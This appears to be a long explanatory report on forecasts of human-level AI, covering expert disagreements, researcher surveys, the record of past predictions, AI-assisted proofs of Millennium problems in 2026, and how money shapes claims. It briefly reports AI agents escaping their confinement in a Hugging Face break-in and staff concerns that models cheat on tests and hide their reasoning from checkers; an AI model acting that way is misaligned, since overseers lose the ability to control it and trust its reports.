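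Yoshua Bengio wants companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. His central fear is that intelligence can serve terrible goals, whether they belong to a machine's users or to the machine itself. He still has some hope. In an AFP interview carried by The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he called the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and argued for treaties and institutions like those that govern nuclear weapons. He is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build trustworthy AI with CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments.

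Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the most pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so a system can end up with goals that nobody intended. They conclude that people could not stop a superintelligence from pursuing such goals and would not survive to learn from the mistake.

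People who disagree with them usually expect a chance to practise on weaker systems. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically, so warning signs will appear in time. Amodei similarly thinks that today's models can teach researchers a lot about what goes wrong. Yudkowsky has long thought that a single project's abilities could instead outpace those of the rest of the world. The Hugging Face break-in fits both accounts. It did little damage and served as a warning, as Christiano would expect, but the agents also escaped the environment meant to confine them.

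The best evidence on this dispute would be the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if that share passes half, people who expect a long wait should revise their assumptions. That would not prove that an explosion of ability was near, because developers may need the extra automation just to keep up the present pace. Some researchers also expect that, once machines can do all research and development, shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight will delay superintelligence by a decade or more. Amodei's account of this summer is evidence against their view, but outsiders cannot fully check it because the companies own the most informative data.

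### Doubts about current methods

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts that large language models can reach the human level. He thinks they lack an internal model of how the world works, grounding in the senses, and the ability to plan. In 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he proposed a different design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which would learn abstract features of the world by observing it.

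Someone who doubts the method can still expect human-level AI early. LeCun said in 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. His central guess is earlier than the median forecast for AGI from the LEAP panel of experts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is more sceptical about what deep learning can ever achieve, and argued in 2022 that it was hitting a wall.

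Believers in scaling point to scaling laws, which describe how a model's predictions improve regularly as developers add computing power and data. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and believers see no principled reason why they should fail at any particular size. But a model's predictions can keep improving without the model acquiring what LeCun thinks it lacks. Good training text is also finite. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows whether text written by models can fully replace it.

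Sarma and colleagues think training runs costing $10 billion or more will be the most informative test. LeCun and Marcus would have to revise their views if the resulting models reasoned reliably about causes, carried out long tasks and coped with problems unlike those in their training data. If the models stayed brittle despite so much extra computing power, believers in scaling would have to reconsider. Higher benchmark scores alone would do little to settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them.

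One version of the doubt already looks weak. It holds that today's systems fall short of AGI and also lack the creativity to invent the methods that would get there. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that he had produced with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*). People dispute what the proof implies about general intelligence, but it is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that such systems cannot help produce new ideas.

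### Doubts about rapid social change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus more on how long people will take to use AI than on what it will be able to do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. A hospital, for example, can't start using a new model for diagnosis as soon as it goes on sale. Regulators first have to approve it, lawyers have to work out who is liable for its mistakes, and managers have to reorganise the work around it.

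Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has the strongest answer to this. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI might redesign the organisation that uses it. It could learn on the job and solve the problems delaying its adoption. That seems plausible for office work, where much of the delay comes from a lack of knowledge and time, but less plausible where the law requires a human decision or the job needs robots that nobody has built.

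Early studies of people using AI at work gave mixed results. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower. The programmers believed they had worked 20% faster, which suggests that users' own estimates are not a reliable measure of productivity. In Denmark, economists found that AI had almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024.

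All of this evidence comes from much weaker systems than those now on sale. We also can't tell from it whether the technology is slow, or fast but still at an early stage. Many economists expect general-purpose technologies to follow a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before the gains appear in national statistics. Both sides can therefore explain the absence of gains so far.

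Sarma and colleagues think this dispute will be hard to settle gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if employment and productivity changed sharply throughout the economy within a few years of a highly capable system going on sale. They would have been right if a system met LEAP's standard for AGI and most professions still worked much as before ten years later.

### Rejection of the idea itself

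Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, raise a more basic objection. In a 2021 paper, they and their colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that produce fluent language by matching patterns in their training data without understanding it. If they are right, a chatbot's fluency is not evidence of progress towards human intelligence. Gebru has also argued, with the philosopher Émile Torres, that AGI is too loosely specified to be a sound engineering goal, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

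The usual answer is that understanding may not matter. A program that does an accountant's work can replace the accountant whether or not it understands tax law, and a program that breaks into a computer system does the same damage whether or not it has a mind. This answers the complaint about parrots better than the complaint about vagueness. LEAP's definition has thresholds that researchers could test, but many people who say they are building AGI use no such definition.

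Better scores would do little to persuade Bender or Gebru, because they question what the scores mean. Reliable success on problems unlike anything in the training data would be stronger evidence against the claim that these systems only reproduce patterns, but it would not answer Gebru's objection to the goal.

### What larger groups of researchers think

Most AI researchers never give interviews, and O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London suspected that a few powerful people were giving a false picture of the field. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they collected 165,226 names from AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 of these researchers, chosen at random, to answer a survey. The survey was unpaid and only in English.

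The analysis covers 4,260 people, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the people in the analysis make up only 4.3% of those invited. The rest could hold quite different views.

Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks or are in balance with them, and 9% thought the risks are greater. The 87% is a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because it includes people who consider the balance even.

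Respondents also answered an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers, placing each in up to three categories. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, meaning human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe.

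That can be consistent with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts asked how likely a disaster is, while UCL asked what worries people most. Someone may think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity and still worry more about fake news, which she sees every day.

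Suppose that 45% of the UCL respondents would also have given extinction at least a 10% chance, and that 3% named it as their main worry. Then about 14 in 15 of that 45% must have named something else. That proportion is large but believable, since the question allows only one answer and the danger may be decades away.

The low figure also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), which covers fears that AI will not share human values or obey people, and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 8.4%, which is still a small minority but more than twice the headline figure. The total would be lower if some answers fell into more than one category.

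O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction. They think this treats respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They have a point, since a person who has never considered the question may write 5% or 10% simply because they were asked for a number. But asking for only one worry, as UCL did, hides how seriously people take their other worries. It is a misreading to cite UCL as evidence that only 3% of researchers take extinction seriously, or AI Impacts as evidence that half of them expect it.

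Many respondents in these larger samples also express both hope and fear. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. O'Donovan and colleagues describe Luye Bao and colleagues' separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were simply positive.

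About half of the researchers in the UCL survey called AGI inevitable. They were much more likely than those who disagreed to say that AI should develop as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). Believing that a very powerful technology is coming seems to raise both hopes and fears. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%).

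Many others shared LeCun's and Marcus's doubt that scaling is enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of them thought "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Asked about priorities, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

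The 76% is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, because a respondent could think scaling will fail and still expect someone to find a better method within five years. The sample is small and comes from a single society. The members answered before the results of 2026, and "current AI approaches" now include much that was new or did not exist then.

### The public and the people inside the laboratories

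The British public is much less hopeful than the researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues took some of their questions from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics to compare the two groups' answers.

| View of AI | AI researchers, worldwide (2024) | UK public (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

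The two groups agreed far more about the harms. Both ranked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime highest. After those, the public worried about worse customer service, and researchers worried about people spending less time together. The comparison is rough because it covers the public in the UK but researchers worldwide, though the UK researchers did not differ much from the rest.

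Bao and colleagues found a similar gap between scientists and the public. About a quarter of the public were sceptical of AI, compared with 9.5% of scientists, and only 4.4% were simply positive. In the United States, a 2025 Pew Research Center report compared the public with 1,013 AI experts. The experts were more optimistic, but both groups wanted more regulation. In the LEAP surveys, the public expected AI to matter less by 2040 than the experts did. None of these figures reflects the Hugging Face break-in or the alarm that followed it, so the public may well be more fearful now.

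Opinion inside the leading companies may have shifted more. In UCL's 2024 survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, the two main concerns were that rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat on them, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them.

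Some of the employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. One researcher told Axios that if companies make models "actually smarter than us", the models will be able to trick people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

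Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what thousands of employees think, especially since worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But some of the sources have worked with models that outsiders have never seen, so their accounts are better evidence of how those models behave than of how many colleagues share their fears.

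## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Until people agree that human-level AI exists, a forecast of when it will arrive can be proved wrong only once its date has passed. A forecast of 1985 was plainly wrong, but if the right answer is 2035, nobody will be able to show for another nine years that a forecast of 2150 was too late. A list of famous failures therefore makes forecasters look too optimistic whether or not they usually are. Their nearer predictions give a fairer check, because a forecast about a test score, a company's revenue or a theorem can turn out to be either too early or too late.

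### Dates that came and went

Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who had helped write the Dartmouth proposal, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation. AI programs could still do only narrow jobs when each deadline passed.

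Turing's forecast for 2000 was right about hardware but too optimistic about software. By then an ordinary personal computer had the billion binary digits of storage he had predicted, but no program could fool interrogators as often as he expected.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 257 predictions about AI, dating from 1950 onwards, to see how typical such errors were. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, had collected the predictions from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI.

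Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If they gave a date only for a less capable machine, or only for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He then compared the 62 that were by people with relevant expertise, such as AI researchers and software developers, with the 33 by journalists, other writers and amateurs.

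The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or so. The most popular choice was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34% of the experts' predictions and 39% of the others. Cynics say forecasters favor a date about twenty years off because it is near enough to make their work seem important, but too far away for anyone to check before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of it.

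They showed only that experts and non-experts chose similar dates, although they concluded that the experts did no better. They accept that the experts could still be more accurate. With only 33 predictions from non-experts, they could also have missed a fairly large difference between the two groups' dates.

By 2012, 15 of the predictions had already failed. These had placed AI about as far in the future as the others did, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that newer predictions share the old faults. But the two groups could look alike even if the latest forecasts are right. If everyone always said "twenty years", every forecast from before 1992 would have failed by 2012, and none of the later ones could have failed yet.

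The collection is also limited to published predictions, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who don't expect it for centuries. One person coded all the forecasts, and he recorded only one year for each, which discarded any information about how sure the forecaster was.

More recent surveys only partly fit the pattern. AI researchers put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023. If the predicted date were just moving back a year every year, that distance would have stayed the same. But 24 years is just inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious, and LEAP's panel also put AGI 24 years away, with a median date of 2050.

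Armstrong and Sotala have a better argument that does not depend on their data. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task recurs, breaks into parts and gives quick feedback. Someone forecasting human-level AI gets almost no feedback. Predictability also depends on the kind of work that remains. People can predict "grind", meaning progress that comes from steady effort and money, fairly well, but they can hardly predict insight. Armstrong and Sotala give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight and whose solution nobody could date. Many forecasters in the collection argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain in some respect, such as operations per second. This argument assumes that only grind is left.

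### Proofs that came sooner than expected

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. That year the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving about 81% or more and another quarter about 30% or less. The most doubtful tenth gave no more than 10%.

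The doubters had serious reasons, since people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years and some of the rest were more than a century old. A mathematician on the panel thought that current AI could apply known techniques but could not do creative work at this level. Another panellist thought there was at most a 60% chance that any of the problems could be solved at all.

The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within 18 months. One doubter dismissed such predictions as coming from corporate spokespeople with vested interests.

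About two months after Hassabis's eighteen-month period ended, the rival company OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Scientific American reports that people had considered the problem far beyond the reach of existing mathematics.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, released by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had found it with Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that researchers announced a second AI-assisted result on the Navier–Stokes equations, also on 20 November.

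Even people following the subject closely had little warning of the proof. In August a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, though it improved a long-standing result on a related problem (Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026)). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That judgement was reasonable, but the proof came three months later.

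The Forecasting Research Institute grades probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the answers to the 2030 and 2040 questions both turn out to be "yes", the experts will score as follows.

| Position among the experts | Forecast for 2030 | Score | Forecast for 2040 | Score |
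|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 10% | 0.81 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Upper quartile | 50% | 0.25 | 81% | 0.04 |

For 2030, then, the median expert's forecast would score much worse than a forecast of 50%. But neither question has formally ended. The panel's question requires credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, at least three of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably necessary. The Riemann proof looks likely to meet these conditions. Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

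The Clay Mathematics Institute is deliberately slow to award its Millennium Prizes. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) require publication in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, at least two further years of scrutiny, and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute may relax the journal conditions if experts advise that a solution is probably correct, but not the two-year wait. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between the solution and the award. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has called the Riemann proof historic, but he says the rules date from before AI and that the institute has not decided about the prize (The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

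Some forecasters anticipated this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also helped write the panel's white paper, explains that he gave 2027 only a 2% chance because the two-year rule required a solution to appear in print before the end of 2025. He gave 2030 a 40% chance, twice the panel's median, and 2040 an 80% chance, largely because he took Hassabis seriously.

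The 2027 question will therefore probably end in "no", and the people who gave it a low probability will score well even if they thought AI incapable of such a proof. The 2030 question could go either way. If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in 2027, the two-year wait will end in 2029, but a delay as long as the one over the Poincaré conjecture would last until 2034. The forecasts for 2040 are the best guide to what the experts thought AI could do, because the formalities should hardly matter by then. Most of them rightly favoured "yes" on that question, but few can have expected the proof to be finished fourteen years early.

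Other groups also expected slower progress than occurred. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to take more than two decades to solve a problem of this kind, placing it among the last of their 39 milestones. On Metaculus, 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance around November 2025 to isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). A stricter Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, so the Riemann proof, which Alpöge steered, would probably not count.

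### Forecasts of how long a task AI can do

A single theorem is little evidence of the general pace of progress. METR's time horizon is more useful because METR updates it whenever it tests a new model. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times in five at tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

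When the LEAP panel's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. Panellists forecast the longest that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already longer than the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes short of the experts'.

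The question is about the longest horizon of the year, so a weaker model released later cannot lower the answer. The experts' forecast can therefore be at most 18 minutes too high, but could be hours too low.

The horizon would have to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December. That is close to the trend METR described in March 2025, when it first published the measure, so the experts seem to have expected progress to continue at its old speed through December. But their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, which implies that the doubling time would then lengthen to between two and a half and three and a quarter years. Some may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, but others may never have compared their two answers. For the eight-hour horizon, the superforecasters gave 2028 and the public gave 2037.

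In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. These figures cannot settle the panel's forecasts because they are for 50% success, and a model can always manage longer tasks if it only has to succeed half the time. Comparing the 27 hours with the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would therefore greatly exaggerate the experts' error.

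### A year of forecasts about AI

Forecasts have erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. The group also helped run a public survey in which 413 people forecast what would happen during 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecasts were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would come to care about AI.

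The group's own staff did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, 41st. Kokotajlo was at a disadvantage because he entered before OpenAI's o3 model appeared and so had less information than most entrants. He came 8th of the 138 people who entered that early. But only staff who agreed to be named are listed, and people with poor scores have less reason to agree.

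Their mistakes are more informative than their ranks. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, where he expected more progress than there was. Kokotajlo and Larsen also expected too much progress on RE-Bench, which tests AI on research engineering. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, scores rose faster than the typical participant expected, and the staff's forecasts were closer. People who expected AI to advance very quickly therefore overestimated progress in some abilities in the same year that most participants underestimated it in another.

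*AI 2027* also gave dates that Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since changed. By late 2025 Kokotajlo thought progress was running somewhat behind the scenario and had moved his own central estimate to around 2030. That was a sensible response to the evidence, and it makes him easier to trust than someone who never revises a date. It also shows how quickly a detailed scenario can go out of date, even when the people who wrote it forecast the coming year better than most.

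### How far a good record carries

Participants in the 2025 survey had a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project remarks that, since they were about right on benchmarks, a naive reader might conclude that such AI is on track for 2030. But participants who expected it by 2030 scored about as well on the year's questions as those who expected it later, so the 2025 results don't favour either view.

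An outcome helps a reader choose between two views if they gave it different probabilities in advance. A reader in 2025 might have been evenly divided between an expert who gave an 81% chance of an AI solution to a Millennium problem by 2040 and one who gave 30%. The solution was 2.7 times as probable on the first view. Now that AI has solved one, the reader should put about 73% on the first expert's view and 27% on the second's (0.81 ÷ 1.11 and 0.30 ÷ 1.11). That is a substantial change, but the second expert may still have had the sounder view. The change applies only to views about mathematics, and how much the proofs imply about other abilities is a separate question.

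General forecasting skill did not help much on this problem either. Some members of the public who answered LEAP's questions had also taken part in other forecasting studies, so the organisers could compare their answers with their past accuracy. On the Millennium question, people with worse records tended to give AI higher chances, and so came closer to what happened. The relationship was weak, and across all the questions no correlation was stronger than 0.27.

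Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts that have already come due as one of the field's main weaknesses. The shortage is gradually easing for benchmarks, where forecasters now get the kind of yearly feedback that Armstrong and Sotala thought experts need. A forecaster who predicts benchmark results well for several years deserves some trust about next year's models. But the only people who have had feedback on forecasts of human-level AI are those, like Simon, whose dates were too early, so skill at forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to forecasting human-level AI.

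The record doesn't justify moving every forecast date later or every date earlier. Moving them later because Simon was wrong would have worked badly for mathematics in 2026, and the Riemann proof is evidence from only one subject in one year. A more reasonable response is to allow for larger errors in both directions and to expect forecasters to revise when events repeatedly surprise them in the same direction. The LEAP experts' AGI dates, which predate the proofs, implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The median expert had given the same chance to AI solving a Millennium problem by 2030.

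## How funding and careers affect what people claim

Most people who forecast human-level AI earn a living from related work. Altman and Amodei run companies that need investors, Huang sells the chips those companies use, and many people who warn about AI depend on donors or readers. Since nobody has a proven record of forecasting human-level AI, listeners often judge a forecast by who gains from it. That is partly reasonable, but money can affect a forecast in several ways, most of which involve no dishonesty.

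### How money can change a forecast

The simplest possibility is that companies exaggerate on purpose to raise capital. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that they do. "Deep hype" means promises to transform civilisation at a point too distant for anyone to check now, which keeps investors interested for longer than ordinary hype would. The promise of general intelligence is also vague enough that a company can change its products and keep making the same promise, whereas a narrow product such as insulin either works or fails.

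Venture capital rewards promises of this kind because investors expect most of their companies to fail and rely on a few enormous successes. Suppose a company would be worth $1 trillion if it built AGI and nothing if it didn't. If it persuades investors that its chance is 2% rather than 1%, their estimate of its expected value rises by $10 billion. The company will very probably fail either way, so its failure would be little evidence of which figure was right.

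AGI promoters' motive to exaggerate is stronger than the evidence that they do so deliberately. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on their public statements and documents, which can show that big promises attract money but not that the promoters disbelieve what they say, since sincere believers would make the same promises.

*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports a more innocent explanation from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge. He suggests that people who are very optimistic about present methods are more likely to join the companies spending heavily on them. Suppose half of all researchers expect AGI within ten years, and they are three times as likely as the others to take a job at such a company. Three-quarters of the company's researchers will then hold that view, although nobody has lied or changed their mind.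 Their agreement is not independent evidence, because the company recruited people who already agreed.

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that businesses have made big investments "and they have to pay off". An executive who has already committed billions to data centres has to justify them to shareholders, and may well start by convincing himself. Kersting is also suspicious when companies warn about their own technology. If a company persuades people that only it can operate AI safely, they will depend on it. But he can explain both optimism and alarm as salesmanship, so nothing a company says about the future could count against his theory.

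Finally, a forecast can help cause what it predicts. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the forecast to every two years. The industry came to treat this forecast, known as Moore's Law, as a timetable, and Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues describe how the Semiconductor Industry Association based its technology roadmaps on Moore's Law, which let companies, investors and governments plan together. Chip makers knew that missing the timetable would put them behind their competitors.

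A forecast of AGI by 2030 could work in the same way, by leading investors to fund data centres and students to enter the field. A company that announces such a date to raise money may therefore make the forecast a little more accurate. But nobody knows whether money and effort are enough to achieve human-level AI, or whether it also needs a new insight.

### Earlier promises and what followed

AI researchers have lost funding after promising too much. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of the field by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. He saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but thought the work meant to join them, such as general-purpose robots, had fallen far short of its promises. Programs that solved small puzzles failed on large problems because the number of possible combinations grew too quickly. The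 council then cut its support for AI at most British universities. Pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because researchers who lose their grants can't easily prove a critic wrong.

The next boom, in expert systems, began with a commercial success. In the early 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and reported savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies bought expert systems too, and specialised computers called Lisp machines to run them. The market for those machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work. Many buyers also found that the systems' rules were expensive to update and failed on unfamiliar cases.

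Japan's government made a much bigger promise in 1982, when it launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason logically, hold conversations and translate languages. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold expert systems, so he stood to gain if Americans took the warning seriously, but he had worked on such systems since the 1960s, long before there was much money in them. The United States and Britain started large programmes in response to Japan's. By 1992 the Japanese project had built working parallel computers but had found hardly any customers for them.

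Japan's Fifth Generation project had a shared target, a timetable and government money, much like the chip industry, but it failed. Chip makers were extending a process that already worked, while the Japanese researchers were betting that logic programming would lead to intelligence. Developers who scale up AI systems today are also extending a trend that has held for years, but expecting it to lead to human-level AI is still a bet.

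Sarma and colleagues point out that spending in earlier booms came nowhere near today's. Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge as rules, was the most ambitious project of the 1980s and received roughly $500 million over a decade. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and similar companies now spend more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. This spending makes the belief look more serious, but it also means that many more people have an investment to justify.

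### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a lot of money at stake in how AGI was defined. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had been achieved, and could have used that decision to deny Microsoft later models. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want a low standard, or at least to keep the threat of declaring AGI, while Microsoft had a reason to want a high one. In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed to set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profits, which was easier to measure but tested OpenAI's commercial success rather than its systems' abilities.

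OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on technical progress. Brockman's "we're there" in September 2026 therefore helped OpenAI far less than a formal declaration could have under the original contract, though he still had a new model to sell.

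### A benchmark that OpenAI paid for

Money can also affect the evidence that forecasters use. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced the score.

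Access to the answers does not prove that OpenAI used them, and Epoch AI said the company had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders could not verify this. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The lower score doesn't prove cheating either, because OpenAI had originally tested a different version of the model with more computing power.

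Meta, like OpenAI, has presented a model in a flattering way. It entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard but released a substantially different version to users. Sarma and colleagues also cite research showing that outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report. Forecasters extrapolate from these scores, so one inflated result can change a forecast date even if the forecaster has no financial interest in it.

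### What Anthropic told investors

Companies have to be more careful when they sell shares to the public. The US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a false statement or important omission in a registration statement without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is therefore a useful comparison with what its executives say in essays and interviews. In November Anthropic went public with a base offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

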